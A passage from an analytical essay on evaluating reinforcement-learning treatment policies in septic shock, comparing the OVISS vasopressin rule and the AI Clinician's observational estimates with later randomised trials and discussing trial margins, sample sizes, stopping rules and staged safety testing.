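Vasopressin is usually the second drug given for septic shock. Guidelines suggest adding it when norepinephrine doesn't raise blood pressure enough, but in early 2025 no randomised trial had established how soon to do so. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) derived a rule from the records of 3,608 patients already on norepinephrine at five Californian hospitals. Every hour for up to five days, the rule recommends whether to start vasopressin, but not what dose to give or when to stop.

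The researchers then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals, about 60% of them from one health system in Pennsylvania.

| In the external records | Clinicians | OVISS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median organ failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
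| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

OVISS and the clinicians differ by only an hour in their median timing of vasopressin. The much larger difference is that OVISS would give the drug to nearly three times as many patients, most of them less ill than those the clinicians chose.

Weighted importance sampling favoured the rule by 31 points on its reward scale (95% interval 15 to 52), but it was a concordance comparison that attracted attention. Kalimouttou and colleagues checked whether the clinicians' action in each hour matched the recommendation, and weighted the patients to adjust for recorded differences in severity. When care matched the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

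About 40% of these patients died, which corresponds to odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.667. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.81 gives odds of 0.54, which is a mortality of 0.54/1.54, or 35%. If the association were causal, following the rule would prevent about 5 deaths per 100 patients, with an interval from roughly 2 to 7. Few treatments in intensive care have achieved that. The conversion is approximate because the odds ratio comes from hourly comparisons, not from two groups of patients treated differently throughout.

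### How well the association stood up to checks

OVISS made a more serious attempt to detect confounding than most studies of learned policies. Anyone can reproduce its E-value of 1.46. For a common outcome, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the ratio of risks, so 0.81 becomes 0.90. Inverting that gives RR = 1.11, and

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46.

To explain away the association, an unrecorded factor would have to make both matching care and survival more likely by that ratio. Kalimouttou and colleagues describe a factor that makes both matching care and death more likely, but that would hide a benefit instead of creating one. The same calculation for 0.91, the weaker end of the interval, gives 1.27, so a smaller bias would make the result statistically insignificant.

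The researchers also ran two falsification tests, which check for associations that shouldn't exist. In one, they checked whether matching the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. It didn't (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). But patients with milder illness die less often in both odd and even hours, so this test would miss confounding by severity of illness, the kind that matters most here.

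The other test used the rule of starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock. Treatment that matched this rule showed no benefit (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30), which is some reassurance that the method doesn't make every rule look good. But the rule is a strange negative control, because if earlier vasopressin saves lives, starting it at two hours should save some.

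Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared OVISS with three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min. All three were associated with higher mortality than the clinicians' choices. But each starts vasopressin only once shock is severe or prolonged, so the comparison doesn't show whether a simple early threshold would have looked as good as the learned rule.

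The association was also sensitive to design choices. It was no longer significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted every component of the reward equally. Adjusting for features of the hospital and the intensive-care unit changed the odds ratio in the Pennsylvania data to 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the overall odds ratio to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11), but this is weaker evidence against the association because the lower factor would be expected to produce a worse policy. With hourly steps, it reduces the weight of a death two days later to 9% of its full value, compared with 62% at 0.99.

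The paper acknowledges most of this, including that nobody had tested the rule prospectively, that none of the data came from low- or middle-income countries, and that the records only partly captured clinicians' judgment. It suggests that early vasopressin might be a sign of closer attention to the patient, and it calls for randomised trials before the rule is used at the bedside.

Other publications were less careful. CHEST Physician presented the association as an effect in its headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*. A 2026 review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, cited OVISS among "emerging data" for starting vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses than guidelines recommend. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argued instead that patients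 who received vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses died more often because they were sicker by then, not because the drug came late.

### A contradictory rule that also looked good

Rimawi's explanation fits a small study from a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) reported that, among 155 patients, mortality was 30.6% when staff had followed the protocol and 52.6% when they hadn't. After adjustment for severity, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high when staff hadn't followed it (1.08 to 4.85).

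This protocol would withhold vasopressin in at least half of the cases where OVISS recommended starting it, because the norepinephrine dose was 0.20 or less. Yet treatment that matched either rule was associated with lower mortality.

One possible reason is that adherence in de Nadal's study partly reflected milder shock, and the adjustment may not have removed all of the difference in severity. Based on the study's percentages, only 35 of the 98 patients with adherent care received vasopressin. The other 63 met the protocol because they never needed 0.25 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. At least 38 of the 57 patients with non-adherent care had reached that dose. De Nadal warns that the study cannot establish causation.

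### VASSPR: earlier against later vasopressin

A randomised trial avoids this problem because the patient's condition doesn't determine which strategy they get. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, VASSPR, at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The two strategies were to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, or to wait until it reached 0.4. Both were within usual practice. The median doses at which OVISS recommended starting the drug (0.20) and the clinicians in its records started it (0.37) fall between the two thresholds.

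The trial used a cluster-crossover design, which randomises hospitals rather than patients. Each hospital began with a randomly chosen strategy and switched to the other every month, so unusually ill patients or unusually good nurses at one hospital would affect both groups. The trial included every adult who received a vasopressor for septic shock.

Nurses in VASSPR had a pre-set computer order to start vasopressin at the threshold then in force, but doctors could ignore it. The trial therefore measured the effect of recommending a strategy, which is the most a hospital could expect from an advisory policy.

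The trial enrolled 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025, nearly twice the planned 2,050. *JAMA* published the results in October 2026. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports no significant difference over 28 days in survival, length of hospital stay or other measures of recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the earlier strategy.

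OVISS had also linked care that matched its policy to less than half the odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support (odds ratio 0.47). VASSPR's main secondary outcome was the number of days without such support, which allowed a direct check of that link. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026), earlier vasopressin did not improve mortality or any other outcome.

How much this rules out depends on the trial's precision and on how differently it treated the two groups. If mortality was about 30%, a trial of this size would have a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points and about a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point benefit like the one OVISS implied. But Peltan and colleagues expected around 30% of patients never to need the 0.1 dose, so the choice of strategy would not affect them. If that and doctors' departures from the assigned strategy halved the true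 difference, the chance of detecting it would drop below 40%. VASSPR is therefore good evidence that recommending early vasopressin does not save 5 lives per 100 patients, but weaker evidence that it saves none.

Peltan, the lead investigator, told Europa Press that it is safe to wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding the drug. The lack of a significant difference supports this claim only to the extent that the confidence interval rules out a harmful increase in deaths from waiting.

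An older trial, VASST, had made the early strategy look promising in 2008. It compared adding vasopressin with giving norepinephrine alone. Mortality at 28 days was 35.4% with vasopressin and 39.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, according to the review *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock*. Among patients with less severe shock, the figures were 26.5% and 35.7%, according to another review, *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*. Both OVISS and the VASSPR protocol cited this subgroup. The evidence that vasopressin's effect differed between these patients and the others was weak (p = 0.10 for the interaction), and VASSPR, with about five times as many patients as VASST's 778, found no survival benefit from starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose.

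### ARISE FLUIDS and the AI Clinician's advice

The trial closest to the AI Clinician's advice is ARISE FLUIDS. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) ran it at 51 hospitals and other sites in three countries and published it in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. It enrolled patients who had come to an emergency department with septic shock and still had low blood pressure after at least a litre of fluid.

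In the vasopressor group, staff stopped resuscitation fluid and started a vasopressor at once, giving extra fluid only in doses of 250 mL. In the fluids group, staff gave as much as another litre in the first hour, then doses of 500 mL if needed, and added a vasopressor later if blood pressure stayed low. The assigned treatment lasted between 6 and 24 hours. The trial randomised 1,000 patients and analysed 963, because the others had not given consent.

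| | Vasopressor group | Fluids group |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in 24 hours | 1,140 mL | 2,248 mL |
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median time to first vasopressor | 0.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.6% | 5.0% |

Patients received clearly different treatment under the strategies, but the main outcome was identical. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 days worse to 2.7 days better. Peake and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 7 days.

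Deaths can rise without much change in the median for that outcome. A patient who died counted as 0 days, but the median depends on the middle patient, who survived in both groups. An intensive-care specialist commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal objected that the median "hides" higher mortality in the vasopressor group at 28 and 90 days, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the AI Clinician's advice were right, we would expect lower mortality in that group.

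Patients given less fluid did have fewer cases of pulmonary oedema, about 3 against 24. Staff knew which treatment each patient received and may have looked harder for oedema in those given more fluid, but fluid is known to cause oedema and the gap is large. Following the advice to give less fluid may well prevent pulmonary oedema without saving lives.

Two earlier trials, each with more than 1,500 patients, also found no reduction in mortality. CLOVERS, in the United States, combined restricted fluid with earlier vasopressors, and CLASSIC, mostly in Europe, restricted fluid for patients already in intensive care. Peake and colleagues note that CLOVERS, the largest trial of restricted fluid in early septic shock, stopped early because it was unlikely to show a benefit. They also cite pooled analyses whose estimates were too imprecise to exclude an important benefit or harm.

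### What the gap between records and trials means

| General advice | Estimate from records | Closest trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start vasopressin earlier | OVISS: about 5 fewer deaths per 100 patients | VASSPR | No significant difference in survival |
| Less fluid, more vasopressor | AI Clinician: deaths fall by more than half | ARISE FLUIDS | No difference in days alive and out of hospital |

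The AI Clinician's estimate was the more extreme of the two, and the fluid trials gave no evidence of an effect that large. However, those trials covered the first hours of septic shock, while the AI Clinician's recommendations covered up to three days of care and included patients without shock, so the trials test its recommendations less directly than VASSPR tests OVISS's.

A policy that adapts to the patient can reduce mortality even if treating everyone the same way does not. Suppose early vasopressin lowers mortality by 5 percentage points in half of all patients and raises it by 5 points in the other half. Giving it early to everyone would not change average mortality, but a rule that gave it early only to the half it helps would lower overall mortality by 2.5 points. A defender of OVISS could also argue that VASSPR's result was to be expected, because OVISS's own analysis found no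 benefit from starting vasopressin in everyone at two hours.

This defence would be stronger if OVISS were more selective. To simplify, suppose the only choice is between early and late vasopressin, and the rule chooses early for 87% of patients. Suppose also that the rule lowers mortality by 5 points compared with treating everyone late, but that treating everyone early changes nothing. Early treatment would then have to raise mortality among the remaining 13% by about 38 points (5/0.13). Even if treating everyone early lowered mortality by 3 points and VASSPR failed to detect it, the increase would have to be about 15 points (2/0.13). Vasopressin has serious side effects, but doctors would very likely have noticed if giving it early were that dangerous to so many patients.

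OVISS recommends a specific hour to start vasopressin, not just an early or late start, so some benefit could come from choosing the right hour. In a quarter of its recommendations, norepinephrine had already reached at least 0.45 µg/kg/min, above even VASSPR's higher threshold. But the records contain little evidence about exact timing. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom OVISS recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour.

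The simplest explanation is that most of the 5 points came from confounding and choices in the analysis, and that any real benefit of the rule is much smaller. Differences between the hospitals, or treatment groups that were too alike in VASSPR, could account for part of the gap. The trials cannot show how much each of these contributed. In any case, for a hospital deciding whether to use a policy, the adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 was a poor guide to what happened when hospitals started the drug earlier, even though it was consistent across three outside databases.

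The trial's investigators found the possible rise in cardiogenic shock because they monitored side effects. The OVISS study had not measured this harm in the patient records. Its reward counted death, lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and the norepinephrine dose, with no separate term for cardiogenic shock, and its secondary outcomes were ventilation and kidney support.

### A trial of the rule itself

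VASSPR's own data could provide a first test without treating new patients. Researchers could run OVISS on each patient's measurements at the moment norepinephrine reached 0.1 µg/kg/min, then separate the patients for whom it recommended vasopressin from those for whom it recommended waiting. Within each group, the hospital's strategy that month was assigned at random, so unrecorded differences in severity could no longer create a false benefit. If OVISS correctly identifies who benefits, the earlier strategy should have done better in the first group and worse in the second. The second group might be small, which would make its result imprecise.

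A full test would randomise whether doctors see the rule's advice. The software would calculate a recommendation every hour for all patients but display it for only half of them, and the others would receive usual care. Hospitals already have most of what this requires. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a planned 300-patient pilot at the Cleveland Clinic in which software in the electronic health record randomises patients to early or standard vasopressin. The pilot mainly aims to show that the software can produce two groups that start the drug at clearly different norepinephrine doses. A trial of OVISS could replace the fixed norepinephrine dose with the rule's hourly recommendation.

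Doctors who see the advice for one patient may start to treat others the same way, which would make the two groups more alike. Switching whole hospitals from month to month, as VASSPR did, reduces this problem, but doctors will still remember what the software recommended the month before.

Such a trial also needs a third group, in which doctors start vasopressin at a simple early threshold. If the learned rule beat usual care but did no better than the threshold, the benefit would come from giving vasopressin earlier, and a hospital could get it from a one-line protocol. Only an advantage over the threshold would show that adapting the decision to each patient had helped. The investigators would have to keep the rule unchanged throughout, because a version retrained halfway would be a different treatment. They would also have to count cases of cardiogenic shock and loss of blood flow to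 the fingers or gut, in addition to deaths.

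## How much evidence does medicine ask for, and how much harm can that evidence rule out?

Medicine has no general limit on the residual risk of a new treatment. The closest equivalent is the margin that investigators set for a particular trial. In four well-known trials of antibiotic treatment in seriously ill patients, this margin ranged from 4 to 10 extra deaths per 100 patients. Ruling out a smaller increase takes many thousands of patients, and a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 can easily go unnoticed until a treatment is in wide use.

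### Equipoise

Before a trial starts, an ethics committee has to decide whether it is fair to assign patients' treatments at random. The usual test is clinical equipoise, which the philosopher Benjamin Freedman described in 1987 as honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. An individual doctor may have a strong preference, as long as the profession is divided.

VASSPR and ARISE FLUIDS could meet this test because doctors already used the strategies they compared. A learned policy is harder to judge. Experts disagree about the AI Clinician as a whole, but it might recommend some doses that no doctor would defend for that patient, and there would be no equipoise about those doses. Investigators can restrict the policy to treatments that some competent doctors would choose, but the trial then tests only the restricted version.

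Equipoise depends on what experts believe, so biased evidence can destroy it. If doctors had accepted the estimate that OVISS would save about 5 lives per 100 patients, many would have refused to delay vasopressin for half their patients, and nobody would have found out how doubtful the estimate was.

### How investigators choose a margin

A non-inferiority margin is the amount of worsening in an outcome that a trial is designed to rule out. A new treatment passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its difference from the old one lies on the safe side of the margin. *Efficacy and Safety of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL versus 100 U/mL* compared a new insulin with an old one on HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. To pass, the new insulin needed the upper end of the interval to be below 0.4 percentage points. If it passed, the investigators then tested whether it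 was better than the old one.

When earlier trials have measured how much the existing treatment helps, investigators can set the margin so that the new treatment keeps most of that benefit. If an antibiotic lowers mortality by 10 percentage points compared with no treatment, a margin of 5 points preserves at least half of the gain. Nobody has a comparable figure for the usual way of dosing fluids and vasopressors, so a margin for a sepsis policy would have to come from judgment about how many extra deaths are tolerable. Cost also influences the choice, because a trial with a wider margin needs fewer patients.

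Trials of shorter antibiotic courses are real examples. PRORATA in France, SAPS in the Netherlands and ADAPT-Sepsis in Britain used procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, to help decide when to stop treatment. BALANCE, an international trial led from Canada, compared 7 days of antibiotics with 14 for bloodstream infections, and about half of its patients were in intensive care.

| Trial | Margin for increase in mortality | Observed difference in mortality (percentage points) |
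|---|---|---|
| PRORATA (2010) | 10 points | +3.8 at 60 days (90% interval −2.1 to +9.7) |
| SAPS (2016) | 8 points | −5.4 at 28 days (−9.5 to −1.2) |
| ADAPT-Sepsis (2024) | 5.4 points | +1.6 at 28 days (−2.2 to +5.3) |
| BALANCE (2024) | 4 points | −1.6 at 90 days (−4.0 to +0.8) |

All four passed, although the ADAPT-Sepsis result was compatible with 5 extra deaths per 100 patients. The investigators had a reason to accept some uncertainty about mortality, because shorter antibiotic courses have fewer side effects and slow the spread of resistant bacteria. A learned policy whose only promised benefit is better survival has no other benefit to justify a risk of extra deaths. Its developers should have to show that it lowers mortality, unless they can name another benefit, such as less fluid in the lungs, and explain how much risk that benefit justifies.

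A non-inferiority margin can also be so wide that a treatment that increases deaths still meets it. NICE-SUGAR, a trial of about 6,000 intensive-care patients published in 2009, compared tight control of blood sugar with a more relaxed target. Many hospitals had adopted tight control after a single-centre trial reported fewer deaths with it. In NICE-SUGAR, mortality was 27.5% with tight control and 24.9% with the relaxed target, an increase of 2.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.4 to 4.8). The increase was statistically significant, but tight control would still have counted as non-inferior under a 5-point margin, because the whole interval lies below 5 points.

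### How many patients a margin requires

Suppose mortality is 30% under both the policy and usual care. With n patients in each arm, the standard error of the difference in mortality is

SE = √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / n).

The upper end of the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. For the trial to pass 80% of the time, the margin has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, to allow for estimates that come out too high by chance. Setting the margin δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

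n = 2.80² × 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / δ².

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the trial.

| Increase in mortality to rule out | Patients per arm | Patients per arm if whole hospitals are randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 330 | 660 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 16,400 |
| 1 point | 33,000 | 66,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.3 million | 6.6 million |

The last column is higher because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The number of patients has to rise by a factor of

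1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ measures how alike they are. The table assumes 100 patients per hospital and a ρ of 0.01, which nearly doubles the requirement. For a 2-point margin, the trial would need 164 hospitals in each arm. A design in which hospitals switch between strategies, as in VASSPR, can recover much of the loss because each hospital serves as its own comparison.

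These figures depend heavily on the policy's true effect. To rule out a 2-point increase in mortality, a trial needs about 3,700 patients per arm if the policy lowers mortality by 1 point, but about 33,000 per arm if it raises mortality by 1 point, which is still within the margin.

A trial can also find a policy "non-inferior" even if it causes more deaths than the care it was compared with. In a trial with a 5-percentage-point margin and 1,300 patients per arm, a policy that causes 2 extra deaths per 100 patients has a 39% chance of passing. If it were then used for 10,000 patients a year, it would cause 200 extra deaths annually.

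It is even easier for a harmful policy to pass a trial when doctors ignore some of its advice. If they follow only half of it, a policy that would add 4 deaths per 100 patients if always followed might add about 2 in the trial. That result would be correct for hospitals where doctors are equally sceptical, but could badly understate the harm in hospitals where doctors come to trust the software.

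### Stopping rules and safety boards

Large trials usually have a data and safety monitoring board, made up of clinicians and statisticians independent of the investigators. The board examines each treatment group's results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. Investigators stopped a trial of the drug 546C88 for septic shock after their board's review. Mortality at 28 days was 59% with the drug and 49% with placebo, even though the drug raised blood pressure as intended.

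A trial's monitoring board can't stop at the first significant result. If a treatment has no effect and the board tests the accumulating data five times at the usual 5% level, the board has a 14% chance of finding a false difference at least once. Statisticians therefore set stricter limits for early analyses. The common Haybittle–Peto rule requires a difference of about three standard errors.

In the trial with 8,200 patients per arm, suppose the board reviews the data when results are in for a quarter of the patients. A limit of three standard errors would then be 4.3 percentage points, or 88 more deaths under the policy than under usual care. If the policy truly added 3 deaths per 100 patients, the rule would stop the trial at this review only 18% of the time. With a limit of two standard errors, or 59 extra deaths, the chance would be 54%. Investigators often choose a lower limit for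 harm than for benefit, because wrongly abandoning a useful treatment seems less bad than continuing a lethal one.

The limits are advisory, and the board can also act on individual cases, such as a software fault that produces a tenfold dose. A stopping rule for a learned policy should cover such faults separately, because a single one may justify a pause long before mortality changes.

### The rule of three

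A trial without a single tenfold overdose does not show that the fault can't happen. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n.

Finding no cases in 3,000 patients is still compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000, and finding none in 30,000 is compatible with a rate of 1 in 10,000. If one case occurs, ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 patients instead of 3,000.

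This rule is useful for harms that almost never occur under usual care, because the policy probably caused any case that does occur. It doesn't work for respiratory failure, which might affect 5% of patients even without the policy. A trial would need about 750,000 patients per arm to rule out an increase from 5% to 5.1% with the same 80% chance of passing, so investigators have to rely on case reviews.

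### The path from records to patients

A developer can approach a large trial in stages, each of which exposes patients to more of the policy's influence.

| Stage | Who or what influences treatment | Risk question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Clinicians, in the past | Does the policy recommend known dangerous doses, and is a large average benefit or harm plausible? |
| Shadow mode | Clinicians, who don't see the output | Does the software work on live data, and how often would it issue a dangerous dose to current patients? |
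| Small supervised use | Clinicians who see the output | Do staff understand and follow it, and are there frequent serious failures? |
| Randomised trial | The policy in one group, usual care in the other | Does using the policy raise mortality by more than the margin? |

The TARGET statement of 2025 covers the retrospective stage with a 21-item checklist for observational studies that imitate a randomised trial. Researchers using it describe the trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, what each group would receive and when follow-up would start. They then explain how they reproduced each part from the records and which assumptions the analysis needs.

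This discipline reveals a flaw in concordance comparisons. No trial could assign patients to "care that turns out to resemble the recommendations", because the resemblance is known only after treatment. A TARGET-style design for VentPilot would instead compare following the system from a stated hour with continuing usual care. Confounding would remain a problem, because following a checklist doesn't supply data missing from the records.

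The next stage is shadow mode, a "silent" trial that University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) calls a key first step before a model is used in patient care. Shadow mode can reveal a broken data feed, a unit error or a change in the kind of patient admitted, but not whether patients would do better under the policy, because clinicians still choose every treatment.

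IntelliLung shows how long this stage can take. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes IntelliLung's ventilator algorithm as reinforcement learning. According to FindATrial's *Smart lung support for adults on a ventilator in the ICU*, the software will run alongside routine care for an estimated 530 patients at five sites. Syfrah (2024), a site that tracks clinical trials, lists an end date of December 2027, and the main result will be only how often the software agreed with staff.

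DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline from 2022, covers the first use of such systems in live care. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers following it report errors and threats to patient safety, how often users followed the system's advice, how they learned to use the system, and whether the software changed during the study. The guideline is meant to help small studies provide enough information to plan a larger trial. It does not set an error rate above which a developer should stop.

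### The AI Clinician's live studies

Imperial College London registered two studies of the AI Clinician in British hospitals. The first, XP1, was to include 15 patients. The college's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* describes two stages at two National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals. The software would first run in shadow mode so researchers could compare its recommendations with the doses patients received. Clinicians would then see the recommendations and judge whether they were acceptable.

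Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes XP1 in more detail. Off-duty intensive-care doctors reviewed batches of de-identified patient data, and the investigators used these reviews to connect the software to live records and check its safety in current British patients. The record doesn't give the number of unsafe recommendations or any other result.

XP2 was to run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units. Its 64 planned participants included senior doctors as well as patients, so fewer than 64 would be patients. According to Syfrah, the measures included whether doctors agreed with the recommended dose and whether they would step in if a machine gave it automatically. The study was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial.

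Both studies excluded patients whom doctors didn't expect to survive 24 hours and those with limits on their care, such as a decision against vasopressors. This avoids confusing comfort care with recovery, which is a problem in the old records. It also means the studies provide little evidence about the patients closest to death.

The registry lists the status of both studies as "unknown", and neither record contains results. XP2 was due to finish in June 2023, but Imperial College London last updated its entry on 28 February 2023, the day the study was due to start. Even complete success would have provided little evidence about harm. If none of XP1's 15 patients had received a dangerous recommendation, up to 18% of similar patients could still have received one.

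### Insulin policies tested on patients

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy for dosing insulin. The researchers used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to model how blood sugar responds to treatment. The policy learned by trying doses on this model, and a second part of the training kept it close to what clinicians prescribed.

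The team first tested version 1.0 against reference doses that a panel of experts agreed on for 40 earlier patients. The policy's average error was 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. For another 45 patients from outside the development hospital, a panel that didn't know the source of each plan preferred the policy's plan in about 64% of comparisons. The developers then connected the software to the hospital's system, where specialists judged its advice for 20 current patients.

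After that, 16 patients received five days of treatment guided by the policy. Doctors reviewed the recommendations and adopted 90.2% of them. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 mmol/L on the first day to 8.6 mmol/L on the last, and the share of time below 3.9 mmol/L, the lower end of the target range, stayed at just over 1%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning blood sugar low enough to require clinical intervention.

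The trial had no comparison group. The patients had come to hospital to get their blood sugar under control, so they would probably have improved under ordinary specialist care too. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a later randomised trial, assigned 149 patients at three hospitals, including the same Shanghai hospital, to dosing by software or by senior specialists. The main outcome was the share of time that blood sugar stayed within a target range, with a non-inferiority margin of 6 percentage points. That share was 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with the specialists, a difference of 2.7 points in the software's favour (−2.7 to 8.0). The software met the non-inferiority criterion because the lower end of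 the interval was above −6.

Doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations, so the trial mainly tested the software's doses rather than the doctors' corrections. But the investigators set no margin for dangerously low blood sugar and treated that comparison as exploratory. None of the 75 patients in the software group had a severe episode, but the true rate could still be as high as 4%. The trial excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease. The paper also doesn't identify the software as reinforcement learning or as Wang and colleagues' version 1.0, so the trial can't simply count as a test of their policy.

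In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (October 2026) found seven randomised trials of various AI insulin systems, including this one. None reported an increase in severe hypoglycaemia, but the trials were small and short. A further trial, Shanghai Zhongshan Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards*, was recruiting 140 patients in August 2025. It would extend the evidence to general wards but would still be too small to rule out rare harms.

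An insulin policy is easier to test than a sepsis policy. Staff can measure blood sugar several times a day and see the effect of a dose within hours, so even 16 patients provide many useful observations of how well the policy controls blood sugar. A sepsis policy is supposed to prevent death, and each patient provides only one observation of that outcome. A change in blood pressure is an unreliable substitute for it.

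### The cost of waiting for a trial

A trial delays the benefits of a policy that works. The AI Clinician's developers estimate in the XP1 record that it could reduce mortality by 10% in relative terms and save more than 1,000 lives a year in the United Kingdom. If mortality were 30%, that reduction would lower it to 27%, and a trial would need about 3,550 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. VASSPR enrolled about 220 patients a month. At that pace, recruitment would take more than two and a half years. If the estimate is right, a three-year delay would lead to about 3,000 deaths that the policy could have prevented.

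But the estimate might be wrong, and the policy might do harm. Suppose the policy has a 30% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year, a 20% chance of causing 1,000 extra deaths a year, and a 50% chance of making no difference, and that hospitals would use it for ten years. Without a trial, nobody would notice the harm, because a 3-percentage-point rise in mortality is easy to mistake for a change in the kind of patient admitted.

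- Immediate adoption saves 1,000 lives on average: 0.3 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 10,000.
- A three-year trial, followed by adoption only if the policy works, saves 2,100: 0.3 × 7,000.

The trial is better even though immediate adoption would do more good than harm on average. Under these assumptions, waiting for the trial is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is more than three-tenths of the chance of an equally large benefit, which here means more than 9%. It would be hard to argue that a sepsis policy's chance of harm is below 9%, because estimates from records can be badly wrong and the 2026 trials gave little support to the policies' general advice.

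This calculation assumes that the trial gives the right answer and that nobody benefits while it is running, although half of the trial's patients would receive the policy. Hospitals could shorten the delay further by introducing the software in random order and using the hospitals still waiting for it as the comparison. This approach makes sense only after the earlier stages have ruled out frequent serious failures.

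### Does a trial of one version cover the next?

Software can change faster than a trial can finish. If developers retrain a policy each year, a three-year trial will end after hospitals have stopped using the version it tested. Strictly, a trial provides evidence only for the version its patients received, but requiring a new mortality trial after every update would make updates almost impossible.

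How far the evidence for one version of a system applies to the next depends on what changed. Rodrigues and colleagues describe how the developers of an automated insulin system replaced its controller with a neural network about 300 times smaller. The developers ran both controllers on existing data and found that 99% of the small insulin doses differed by less than 0.032 units. None differed when blood sugar was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous. They then tested the new version on six people. Comparing doses was a sensible check because the new controller was designed to give the same doses as the old one.

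A retrained sepsis policy is meant to recommend different doses from the old version. Developers can run it on the records of trial patients treated under the old version and count how many would have received different advice at any point. As long as doctors respond to the advice in the same way, patients who would have received the same advice throughout should have the same outcomes, so the new risk is confined to the rest.

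If 1% of recommendations change, independently of one another, and each patient has 18 decisions, about 17% of patients receive different advice at least once. If the new advice raises those patients' mortality by 10 percentage points, overall mortality rises by about 1.7 points, nearly all of the 2-point margin that took 8,200 patients per arm to test.

A developer could therefore set a limit in advance on the share of patients whose advice may change before another trial is needed. Some regulators accept change-control plans that describe such updates beforehand. The developer should add up the changes since the version tested in the trial, because ten updates that each change the advice for 2% of patients could together change it for nearly a fifth of them.

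## How are limits on dangerous recommendations set and enforced?

Clinicians usually set limits on dangerous recommendations by judgment, and developers enforce them during training, in the bedside software, or both. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) give the fullest example for sepsis in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They described four kinds of dangerous treatment decision and retrained the AI Clinician to avoid them, but it still recommended nearly 19,000 such decisions. Other methods mathematically guarantee that a policy is little or no worse than usual care, but the guarantee requires far more data than any hospital has, and confounding can make it false.

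### The AMLAS method

Festor and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It provides a development process and argument templates that a developer uses to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) note that developer and regulator usually negotiate what "acceptably safe" means, and suggest that a safety case should have the more modest aim of making the system's risks explicit.

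AMLAS has six stages:

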